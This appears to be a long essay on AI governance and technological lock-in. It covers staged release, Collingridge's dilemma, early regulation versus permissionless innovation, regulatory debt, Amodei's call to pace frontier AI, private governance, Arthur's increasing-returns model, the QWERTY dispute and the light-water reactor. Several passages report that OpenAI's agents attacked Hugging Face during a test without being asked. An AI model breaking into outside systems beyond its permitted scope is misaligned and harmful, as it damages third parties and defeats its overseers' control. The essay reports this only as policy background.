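OpenAI has acted on part of this. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model given only a broad goal can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI acted before a disaster, which counts against the simplest version of Brundage's charge. But it was applying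 its own framework, and it has the most to lose commercially by stopping.

### Staged access without mass release

"Deployment" can mean letting a few dozen employees use a model or selling it to hundreds of millions of people, and an argument for the first does not necessarily support the second. OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model, repaired them and tested the repairs without selling access to anyone. The episode supports iterative deployment, as OpenAI says, but it is much weaker support for commercial release.

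A small trial can miss rare faults. If a fault occurs at random once in a million conversations, it has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a trial of 100,000 conversations and about a 95 per cent chance in a trial of three million. But the larger trial would need only 10,000 people having 300 conversations each, which is still a tiny fraction of the market.

A harder problem is that the testers a company chooses may not behave like the public, which includes children, fraudsters and people in distress. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" should decide who gets early access, to bring in a wider range of uses. A board could also reassure outside auditors that they would not lose access for writing an unflattering report. GPT-2's partners had no such protection and, according to Solaiman and colleagues, needed OpenAI's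 written approval to publish, though OpenAI could refuse it only on safety grounds.

Staged access has its own dangers, because a model withheld from customers may still be able to reach systems outside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. OpenAI wrote this after its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The company paused part of its training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

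The best safety reason to release a model beyond a trial is that it gives society time to adapt. Schools are unlikely to change their exams because of a program that only 10,000 people have tried. Publishing examples of a model's output helps somewhat, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 so that researchers could study how to detect it, but many people take a technology seriously only once they have used it. Releases also have to be far enough apart. If a company releases a new model before anyone has finished studying the last one, people have more to adapt to and little time to do it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

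Mass release also has effects that a trial mostly lacks. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deploys iteratively mainly for commercial reasons, and that the safety case supports the same policy at present only by coincidence. In his view, ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a rush of spending on AI, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. Those are some of the forces that critics blame for fixing the design of AI too early. A developer could learn a good deal about a model's faults from a trial with 10,000 users, while creating far fewer of the customers, habits and investments that make a model hard to abandon. The trial would also bring in far less money, so a company that depends on sales has a strong reason to keep its trials short.

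## The case for early rules and the case for waiting

A government could make AI companies run longer trials before they release a model, set standards for how they build AI, or pay for designs that the market neglects. The difficulty is knowing when to step in. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and both sides of the argument over AI rules can draw on his account.

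### Collingridge's dilemma and his answer

When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, changing it has become slow and expensive. This is the Collingridge dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects only become evident as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. Those steps also make the technology hard to remove.

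Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite Collingridge's dilemma much more than they engage with the rest of his work. Collingridge assumed that governments would make mistakes, and he didn't expect them to escape the dilemma by predicting better. He looked instead for decisions that would be easy to correct if they proved wrong, and he called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost".

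Suppose a town can get its electricity from either one big power station or a hundred small generators. The big station may produce cheaper power, but if it turns out to be a mistake, the town has already spent all the money. With the generators, it can stop after the tenth. Collingridge therefore favoured small units, low fixed costs and keeping several options open, even though this often means giving up economies of scale. He also thought people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps.

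Collingridge looked for four warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling list nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle among his cases. Leading AI models show some of these signs because they depend on expensive chips and data centres, but developers can alter a finished model fairly cheaply. By his test, AI products look easier to correct than the infrastructure behind them.

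He also described a trap he called the "hedging circle". Planners expect demand for electricity to grow, so they build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers get used to plentiful power and use more of it, which makes the forecast look right. The planners then build again without giving energy efficiency a proper trial. AI companies could do the same with data centres if plentiful computing power encourages them to design products that use a lot of it, and rising demand would then be poor evidence that they had been right to build them.

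Collingridge's answer resembles iterative deployment in that both take small steps and constantly search for errors. But Collingridge also wanted to keep other paths open, and a company can take many small steps down a single path. He wanted rival interest groups to share power, each with a veto, whereas under iterative deployment a company decides for itself when to release a model. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how to give those people real influence. For a technology with almost a billion users, giving every group a veto could stop nearly everything.

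Collingridge's approach also conflicts with some proposals for early action. Genus and Stirling take it to imply that governments should not subsidise favoured technologies or try to pick winners. Mazzucato and Gernone ask governments to help choose AI's dominant design, which comes close to picking a winner. Public funding for several competing designs would fit Collingridge's approach better.

### Acting while the choice is open

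The political theorist Langdon Winner gave a reason to act early in a 1980 essay. He argued that "by far the greatest latitude of choice" exists when people first introduce a technology (quoted in Leach, 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*). In his view, equipment, investment and habit then fix the early choices in place.

One of Winner's examples is a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed in the 1950s. It let large farms pick tomatoes quickly with few workers, and the industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. An organisation representing farm workers sued the university for spending public money on a machine that benefited a few private interests. But the harvester had already spread, and many people dismissed its opponents as enemies of progress.

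Winner is persuasive about when people are free to choose, but people also need to know what to choose. In 2017 a government could have steered researchers away from the transformer with little disruption, but it had no good reason to. Two later programmes are meant to improve what governments know while they can still act on it.

David Guston and other scholars developed anticipatory governance, largely around nanotechnology. They ask that governments, before they need a specific law, build three abilities: imagining several plausible futures, involving the public, and bringing social scientists into laboratories so that researchers can change course as they work. The government's role is mainly to pay for this work and keep it going.

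In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten argue that researchers and the public bodies that fund them should anticipate the effects of research, include outsiders, reflect on their own motives and change direction in response. UK research councils tried this with SPICE, a project on cooling the climate, whose researchers wanted to test a hose held up by a balloon. An independent panel had to review the plan first. The councils postponed the test in 2011 to allow more discussion, and the researchers called it off the next year, partly because of a dispute over a patent application.

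The councils could stop SPICE because they funded it. Most leading AI companies fund their own research, so a government would need other powers, such as licensing or its own purchasing. Genus and Stirling also warn that responsible innovation can be reduced to advice on carrying out a project somebody has already chosen. Public consultation about a chatbot's tone, for example, would do little for people who doubt that the product should be a chatbot.

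### California's policy window

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for Governor Gavin Newsom, who had asked for advice in September 2024. The report argues that early choices about AI design and policy create path dependence, and that California's opportunity to set up effective rules may not last. Its main example is the internet, whose early designers left security weaknesses that later users inherited.

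Advocates of early rules think governments can act before harm occurs, because evidence includes theory, simulation and historical comparison. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would be destructive. In 1968, researchers reporting to the American Petroleum Institute judged that a 25 per cent rise in carbon dioxide by 2000 was realistic, and linked such rises to melting ice caps and higher seas. Energy companies had good enough forecasts to justify action decades before the worst effects.

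Forecasts about AI are much less settled. Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts think large-scale harm is decades away, while others believe it could come within months. They don't claim to know who is right. So they mostly recommend rules that would produce more evidence:

- Companies would publish information about their data, security and safety testing.
- The law would protect whistleblowers, and outside researchers who test models in good faith.
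- Developers and others would report serious incidents after release, so that regulators could see which existing powers were falling short.

These rules are a sensible way to handle the dilemma because they address the lack of knowledge without choosing a design. They should also be fairly easy to reverse, since a legislature can simply drop a reporting requirement. But they only help if somebody acts on the evidence they produce.

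Tobacco regulation shows that an early rule can do harm if it is too weak and gets in the way of a better one. Good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own research supported it. Yet the first federal regulation, in 1966, required only a warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied against stronger warnings, and weaker federal rules then overrode some states' attempts to go further. In 1998, after decades of avoidable illness, the companies settled with the states for at least $200 billion over the next 25 years.

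The choice of cases favours early action, though. The three main cases (the internet, tobacco and energy) are about governments that acted too late or too weakly, and the three shorter ones (pesticides, building codes and seat belts) are about rules that worked. None is about a government that acted too soon, so the six cases can show that waiting sometimes does harm, but not how often it does.

### Regulatory debt

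A government that acts early but badly may make later action harder. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) borrow the idea of "technical debt" from software, where shortcuts taken to finish on time make each later change harder. Regulatory debt builds up when governments stretch laws written for other purposes or industries to cover a new technology, instead of passing suitable ones.

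Ramzanali and Lenhart's best evidence comes from privacy. In 1973 a US government committee proposed a general code for personal data that would ban secret databases and let people see and correct their records. Congress wrote those principles into the Privacy Act of 1974 but applied it only to federal agencies. It then dealt with private companies one industry or scandal at a time. In 1988, for instance, it protected video rental records after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's. When the internet became commercial in the 1990s, no general privacy law covered the companies that collected data on it.

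Ramzanali and Lenhart see the same habit in AI policy. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which regulate what leaves the country, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. After informal negotiations, officials lifted the restriction within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart would rather have Congress create an expert agency with powers over safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection, since AI companies depend on neighbouring markets such as cloud computing and search.

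The privacy example shows that a gap in the law can last for decades, which undermines the case for waiting to fill it. But it is less clear that one large agency is the answer, because if Congress created it in a hurry and got its powers wrong, the mistake would be hard to correct. Programmers also have a good reason to take on technical debt, since getting a working product sooner may be worth some cleanup later. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that narrow rules for a few leading companies may be necessary now. The danger is that Congress will pass those rules and never return to the rest.

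### Amodei's call to slow down

Some of the people selling AI now also want more time. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their most capable models. His reasons were that AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

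He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
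3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Amodei does not think companies should have slowed down earlier. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he argues, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn how AI goes wrong from today's models, so he says an extra year or two would be useful now. In Collingridge's terms, Amodei believes the knowledge is now available while some control remains.

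If he is right, waiting until 2026 was the correct decision. But companies also spent those three years acquiring customers, investors and data centres, which makes it harder to slow down. A pause in 2023 might have done little for research but left more freedom to change course. His plan also concerns the speed of AI more than its design. Companies could spend the extra year making the same assistants and agents safer, without anyone trying a different kind of system.

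Amodei has commercial interests too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, mentions the view that the essay was marketing for the sale. Amodei says that coordination would let developers do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. That makes agreement easier, but a deal among the leading companies to slow down might also protect their lead.

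Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both supported the plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would let unreleased progress build up, which OpenAI itself regards as dangerous. It also wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. But Alberto reports that President Trump refused to slow down and that China's *Global Times* saw the plan as an attempt to hold China back.

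In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei doubts that lawmakers can keep up with AI. He therefore wants companies to set standards while legislatures are still working. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could take over its own improvement, and control the pace of the most advanced work. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

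### Permissionless innovation

Opponents of early rules agree that a new technology's effects are hard to predict, but they see this as a reason to wait. Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, made the best-known case for waiting in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should have to show that it will cause serious harm.

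Thierer argues for waiting mainly because nobody can foresee all the good uses of a technology. A rule against a hypothetical harm may also prevent an unforeseen benefit, and people are unlikely to miss a product that never existed. Once a harm is real, governments can respond with much better information, courts can apply existing law on negligence, fraud and contracts, and users and companies adapt. If rule-makers know least at the beginning, it seems odd to ask them to make their most lasting decisions then.

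This is a serious argument, and it works well for harms that are small, visible and easy to trace. If an AI travel agent keeps booking the wrong flights, customers will complain and leave. The argument is weaker for harms like those of tobacco, whose victims had to wait decades for compensation that could not restore their health, and weaker still for a harm that nobody could recover from.

Thierer also attacks the precautionary principle, which he takes to mean that developers must prove a technology harmless before anyone uses it. Hardly any technology could pass that test. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a milder version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A government could accept that version and still let most AI products onto the market without prior approval.

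### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely more on the expected pace of change than on a general presumption of freedom. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions take a long time to reorganise around a new technology even after it works. That would usually leave time to notice problems and respond.

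Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to restrictions on who may have powerful AI. For example, a government worried about hackers could restrict advanced models to a few licensed companies. Or it could help hospitals and software makers repair their systems, and let defenders use the same AI as attackers. They argue that restrictions concentrate power and leave everybody exposed if one of the few companies fails. They also think restrictions will get harder to enforce as more people become able to build capable models.

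They still want governments to fund research into AI's risks, require some transparency from developers and hire more technical experts. These measures are close to the recommendations in the California report, which Narayanan reviewed in draft. So people who disagree sharply about licences may agree about collecting evidence.

Resilience is attractive because it helps against many dangers, including unpredicted ones. But the case for it depends heavily on harm arriving slowly. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face before any customer had adopted them for that purpose, so slow adoption by businesses would not have prevented it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this was a failure of ordinary security, which they also want to improve.

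Slow adoption is less reassuring about lock-in than about dramatic harms, which governments would have plenty of time to notice. If firms take twenty years to reorganise around chat assistants, staff will gradually learn new habits and software makers will build new connections. Each step may look harmless, but by the end switching to something else could be very expensive.

### Wrong categories and protected incumbents

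Early rules can also become outdated because of how they define their scope. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, criticises laws that apply to any model above a threshold, such as an amount of training computation. He thinks such thresholds can fail in two ways.

Rules based on fixed thresholds may miss models that they should cover. Many earlier thresholds would not have applied to the first "reasoning" models, which developers made by adding extensive post-training to an existing model, even though these were among the most capable models in the world. The same thresholds may later cover too much. Today's most advanced model will soon be ordinary, so a fixed threshold will come to include smaller firms that cannot afford to comply. Ball estimates that any expensive capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year.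 Developers also update their models almost weekly, which makes it hard to say what counts as one model.

Ball is right about the categories, but he also proposes a rule. He would regulate the leading companies as a whole, including their internal models and research practices, because companies change more slowly than models. Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are imperfect and recommend ways to update the figures or replace the measure. The problem Ball identifies is a better reason to let regulators revise a definition without a new law than to have no definition.

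Rules can also protect incumbents. An audit that costs $2 million is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but may put a start-up out of business. Bommasani and colleagues warn against such burdens. The companies that know most about a new technology are also well placed to influence the first laws about it. Leach studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

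Ramzanali and Lenhart give a more recent example. Anthropic privately shared a draft bill with lawmakers. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, and it would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. After the draft leaked and critics objected, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.

But large companies can also do well without rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that after the US deregulated airlines, railways, banking and other industries, a few firms came to dominate many of them. They also blame weak regulation for concentration in the technology industry. A legislature can reduce the burden on start-ups by applying the strictest duties only to the largest developers, but it then has to choose a threshold, which raises the problems Ball describes.

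### Private governance

Ball is not simply in favour of waiting. He thinks society needs safeguards at the most advanced level of AI, where it is most likely to be surprised, but he doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough. He proposes a system in which several private regulators compete:

1. The legislature passes a law that sets up the system, and the government authorises and oversees several private bodies.
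2. An AI developer chooses whether to join, and if so, which body will certify it.
3. The body checks whether the developer meets a higher standard of care than the law would otherwise demand.
4. In return, the developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models.

Different bodies could try different standards and ways of checking compliance, so one bad idea would not bind the whole industry. Collingridge similarly wanted several options and small mistakes. The system is also voluntary, so developers would stay out if it worked worse than the existing law.

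Competition between regulators could also make them lenient, since developers would prefer the one that certifies them most easily. Ball acknowledges the danger of a "race to the bottom" and proposes safeguards against it. Ramzanali and Lenhart are sceptical of a related idea, an AI version of FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. They think FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities laws under the supervision of a government agency. Ball's private bodies would also have a government supervisor, but they would lack the kind of detailed law that FINRA enforces, which has developed over nearly a century.

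The protection from lawsuits creates another difficulty. Thierer's case for waiting depends partly on courts remedying harm after it occurs, and Ball would give up some of that remedy in exchange for better checks beforehand. That would be a good trade if the certificates were reliable, but otherwise people harmed by a customer's misuse could lose a claim against the developer and gain very little. A reckless developer could also refuse to join, though it would then remain open to lawsuits.

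### Fixed technology and fixed law

Both sides are worried about lock-in. Those who want early rules fear that investment and habit will make the technology hard to change. Those who want to wait fear that early laws will be hard to repeal, because officials' jobs will come to depend on them and companies that have paid to comply will want their rivals held to the same rules.

The American examples show that legal lock-in is possible, but most are cases of weak law lasting too long. The Privacy Act left out private companies, and the first cigarette warning was feeble. None of the examples shows a strict rule surviving after everyone could see it was useless. The measures that Ball cites for their model thresholds have not proved especially permanent either. A later US administration rescinded the executive order, and Newsom vetoed the California bill. Only the third, the European Union's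 AI Act, is in force.

Collingridge's test applies to rules as well as technologies. A duty to report incidents is easy to correct, and so is a threshold that a regulator can change without new legislation. A new agency is harder to undo, and a large public investment in one design is probably harder still. Restrictions can do lasting damage if companies that might have built something better close before the government lifts them.

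A government that is unsure whether to regulate early or wait could begin with the rules that are easiest to reverse, but these are often also the easiest to weaken. If a law expires after five years, its supporters have to win a second vote to renew it, and by then the companies it covers may be much richer and their products much harder for voters to give up.

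## Whether markets get stuck with inferior technologies

Both sides of the argument over AI rules assume that early choices can become hard to undo. Most economists accept that this sometimes happens, but they disagree about whether markets end up with worse technologies than they could have had. The evidence is a simple mathematical model, a laboratory experiment and some much-disputed history.

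### Arthur's model

The model comes from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). It began as his 1983 paper on the island of drivers, which four leading journals rejected over six years, as Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns*.

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each must choose A or B and keep it. They know what each technology offers at that moment, but they don't consider what later arrivals will do. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price or promote it.

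Half the adopters are of type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are of type S, who naturally prefer B. They arrive in random order. Suppose they get these payoffs, where a and b are the numbers of people who have already adopted A and B:

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.1a | 8 + 0.1b |
| Type S | 8 + 0.1a | 10 + 0.1b |

The first R to arrive gets 10 from A and 8 from B, and so chooses A. Each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's payoff, so a lead of 20 adopters for B cancels out an R's preference for A. If 30 people have adopted A and 51 have adopted B, an R gets 13 from A and 13.1 from B, and chooses B. Likewise, an S chooses A once A's lead passes 20. From then on everybody chooses A, because each new adopter lengthens its lead.

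Until one side locks in, A's lead goes up by one whenever an R arrives and down by one whenever an S arrives, as if by coin toss. If adopters follow their natural preference when the payoffs are equal, a side locks in when its lead reaches 21. From an even start, this takes an average of 21 × 21, or 441, arrivals.

A small head start makes a large difference. A's chance of winning is the distance from its current lead to the point where B would lock in, divided by the distance between the two lock-in points. With an even start, this is 21/42, or 50 per cent. If ten early customers give A a lead of 10, its chance rises to 31/42, or about 74 per cent, even though the contest may take hundreds of arrivals to settle.

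In the model, it is also much cheaper to change the outcome early. Suppose a government wants B to win, but A already leads by 100. An S gets 8 more from A than from B, and an R gets 12 more, so the government must pay the next adopter at least that much to take B, and the adopter after that will still prefer A. If the government pays 80 people in a row, it will spend about 484 on average, and A will still have a lead of 20 and a 98 per cent chance of winning. If the government had instead paid each R to take B from the start, until B was 21 ahead, it would have spent about 10.5 on average, and B would have won for good.

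Lock-in depends on adoption making a technology more attractive, and sometimes adoption does the opposite. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as builders use up the best sites for dams. If each adopter lowered a technology's payoff by 0.1 instead of raising it, people would switch to whichever technology was behind, and the market would end up split about equally. Lock-in also doesn't follow if the gains from adoption run out early. If A and B each stopped improving after 15 adopters, neither could gain an advantage of more than 1.5. That is less than the natural preference of 2, so every R would keep choosing A and every S would keep choosing B.

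### How everyone can choose the worse technology

In this first example, chance determines which technology wins, but the winner is not inferior. A suits the Rs exactly as well as B suits the Ss, so the total payoff is likely to be about the same whichever wins.

Arthur also considers what happens if all adopters are alike. Suppose that everybody gets 10 + 0.1a from A and 4 + 0.3b from B, where a and b are the numbers of people who have already chosen each. The first person chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. The second would get 10.1 from A and still only 4 from B, so also chooses A. Nobody ever chooses B, although its payoff would have grown three times as fast with each adoption.

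| Earlier adopters | Payoff if all of them chose A | Payoff if all of them had chosen B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

After 30 adoptions, B would offer the higher payoff. Each person made the best choice available, and bad luck played no part, but the hundred-and-first adopter gets 20 instead of the 34 that B would have given if the first hundred had chosen it.

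However, B is the better choice only for a larger market, and its early adopters would have had to accept lower returns than A offered. If 61 people or fewer ever adopt either technology, they do at least as well in total by choosing A.

A company that owned B might pay the first adopter 6, the second 5.7 and so on, until B had 20 users and could attract more without help. This would cost 63 in total, and the company could recover the money by charging later users for a technology that served them much better than A. Arthur rules this out by assuming that nobody owns either technology. Real companies sell new products at a loss to win customers. But B's owner would need to know how fast B was going to improve and convince investors of it, and A's owner could offer discounts too.

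Arthur also found that people who look ahead may make lock-in worse, because anyone who expects A to win has another reason to choose it. Simulations in *Backing the Wrong Horse*, the economist Robin Cowan's doctoral thesis, suggested that when technologies improve faster with use, the market locks in sooner and is more likely to lock in an inferior technology. In the example with Rs and Ss, if each adopter added 0.2 instead of 0.1, the market would lock in after 121 arrivals on average instead of 441.

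The model shows that a market of sensible people can get stuck with the worse technology, but not how often this happens. We know how good B would have become because we made up the numbers, but for a real abandoned technology somebody has to estimate how good it would be today after decades of improvement. Arthur suggests, for instance, that the steam car might have been better than the petrol car, which pulled ahead between 1896 and 1898. He cites a 1970 NASA study, which concluded that engineers could design a steam engine for cars that weighed about the same as a petrol engine and cost no more to fuel. That steam engine was only a design on paper, whereas the petrol engine had been on the road for over seventy years.

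### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that the typewriter industry settled on the wrong layout through a series of accidents in the nineteenth century.

Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its letters were on metal arms called typebars, which tended to jam when the typist hit keys in quick succession. The sheet of paper hid the point where the typebars struck, so a typist might not notice a jam until she had printed the same letter many times. Sholes spent the next six years improving the machine and rearranged the keys to reduce jams. Remington, the arms manufacturer, took over production in 1873 and made the last changes to the layout, which put all the letters of TYPE WRITER in the top row so that a salesman could type the name quickly.

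QWERTY's early lead was tiny. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam and could use a more sensible layout, the "Ideal", whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving rapidly towards QWERTY.

David's explanation is touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. As more typists learned QWERTY, offices had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. It was also becoming cheap for manufacturers to change the keys on their machines, but it was still hard for typists to learn a new layout, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

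This explains why QWERTY lasted, but it doesn't show that anything else was better. To show that, David relied on the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He wrote that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had found that the Dvorak keyboard made typists efficient enough to repay the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work. He concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

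In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the evidence and found almost nothing to show that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. They suspected that Dvorak himself, a naval officer and expert in time-and-motion studies, had been involved in the Navy's tests, which also treated the two groups of typists differently. They preferred a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, in which ten typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard needed over 25 days of practice to regain their old speed. When the Dvorak group and a group of QWERTY typists then both got further practice, the QWERTY typists improved more. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative".

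The Navy's finding that retraining paid for itself in ten days is also hard to believe because it implies that thousands of firms ignored an easy profit for decades. David argues that employers had little incentive to retrain typists, who could take their new skill to another firm. But if the Navy was right, an employer would lose money only on typists who left within two weeks or so.

Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, also disputes David's history, arguing that QWERTY was not an accident. He finds that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to the problems their makers and users faced. That may have been true in the 1870s, but it is no reason to keep the layout on computers, which have no typebars to jam.

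Many people still repeat David's version of the QWERTY story. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide, cites the layout as a case of the market locking in an inferior technology. QWERTY is a good example of path dependence, since it was designed around typebars and has outlived them by decades, but the evidence that it does any harm is poor.

### Three degrees of path dependence

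In a 1995 article, Liebowitz and Margolis argued that people were using "path dependence" for three different things:

- **First degree.** Early events decided the outcome, but no other outcome would have been better. Driving on the left is an example.
- **Second degree.** The outcome turned out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when it mattered. A town might build its only bridge where most people live, and then find that a new industry draws them all to the other end of the valley.
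- **Third degree.** The outcome is worse, and people could have known this at the time and avoided it at a cost worth paying.

Liebowitz and Margolis think that only the third degree is a market failure, because it makes little sense to blame a market for failing to adopt something nobody knew about. They also expect the third degree to be rare, because anyone who knows of a much better technology can make money from it. Its owner can offer discounts to early customers, rent out the product so that they risk less, or sell an adapter that makes it work with the old one.

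The example in which everybody is alike is a case of the second degree if nobody could have predicted that B would improve so quickly, and of the third if engineers knew it would and the only thing missing was someone to spend 63 on getting B started.

David replied in later essays that Liebowitz and Margolis had confused two questions: how a process unfolds, which is what path dependence describes, and whether the result is efficient. This is a fair point about the definition. But David had claimed both that QWERTY was path dependent and that it was "the wrong system", and the second claim made the story famous.

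His better answer on policy is that governments can try to keep the market from settling on one technology until people know more about the alternatives, so they need not guess which is best. This matters because people learn about a technology largely by using it. If everyone adopts A, nobody finds out how good B could be, so lack of information may be a result of lock-in as well as an excuse for it.

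Second-degree path dependence is therefore more important for AI than Liebowitz and Margolis's scheme suggests. Critics of chat assistants mostly argue that the industry is settling on a design before anyone can know whether another would be better, rather than claiming to know of a better one that companies have rejected. Liebowitz and Margolis could reply that continuing to develop alternatives costs money, that most will turn out to be worse, and that officials are no better than investors at deciding when to stop. Whether a government should pay for more variety depends on how much it would cost to find out if the alternatives are better, and how much it would cost to switch later.

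### A market in the laboratory

Unlike history, an experiment can be run again to see whether the other technology would have won. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had people choose repeatedly between two competing platforms. A platform here is anything that brings users together, such as an auction website, and is worth more to each of them when others use it too. The researchers set the payoffs, so they knew which platform was worse. In some runs they gave the worse platform a head start by making it the only one available at first.

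Hossain and Morgan reported that people "never got stuck on the inferior platform" in 60 runs of the contest (quoted in *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*, a 2009 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution), and concluded that the danger of getting stuck was more theoretical than real (quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys*, 2021).

This is striking because standard theory allows everyone to get stuck on the worse platform, since nobody gains by leaving alone. But 60 runs is a fairly small number. Even if the runs were independent, a 2 per cent chance of getting stuck in each one would leave about a 30 per cent chance of seeing no failures in all 60.

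A bigger problem is that the result depends on the payoffs. Heggedal and Helland (2012) repeated the experiment and got almost the same result. Then they raised the amount players received when they failed to settle on the same platform. This did not change which platform was better for everybody, which was the riskier choice, or how much a player could be sure of getting, but players no longer tended to move to the better platform. So the original experiment shows that people can escape an inferior platform, but not that they usually will.

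The experiment is also quite unlike choosing a typewriter or a power station. The players chose repeatedly, so they could try the other platform and come back, while Arthur's adopters choose once and can't switch. The players also had no years of training to throw away or expensive equipment to replace. The better platform was better from the start, whereas B in the example above needed 30 adopters before it was worth as much as A.

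The experiment is therefore most relevant to products that people can easily try and leave. Hossain and Morgan's players were in a position much like that of someone who uses two chat assistants in one afternoon, and less like that of a company deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions on training a new kind of model.

### The light-water reactor

Nuclear power is a better test, because reactors are expensive and last for decades. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the reactor and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In the 1950s this design had several serious rivals. Canada developed reactors that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, while Britain and France used graphite to slow the neutrons and gas to cool the reactor. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light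 water won largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it intensively.

The Navy wanted a reactor for submarines. Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme, favoured light water because it allowed a compact reactor and engineers already knew a lot about handling water. The *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, went to sea in January 1955.

The American government also wanted a civilian power station quickly, partly to show that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union and Britain in the peaceful use of the atom. The quickest way was to build on the Navy's work, so the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957, used a light-water reactor developed from that work. The government kept funding research, helped European countries buy American reactors, and supplied the enriched uranium that these reactors needed and few other countries could make.

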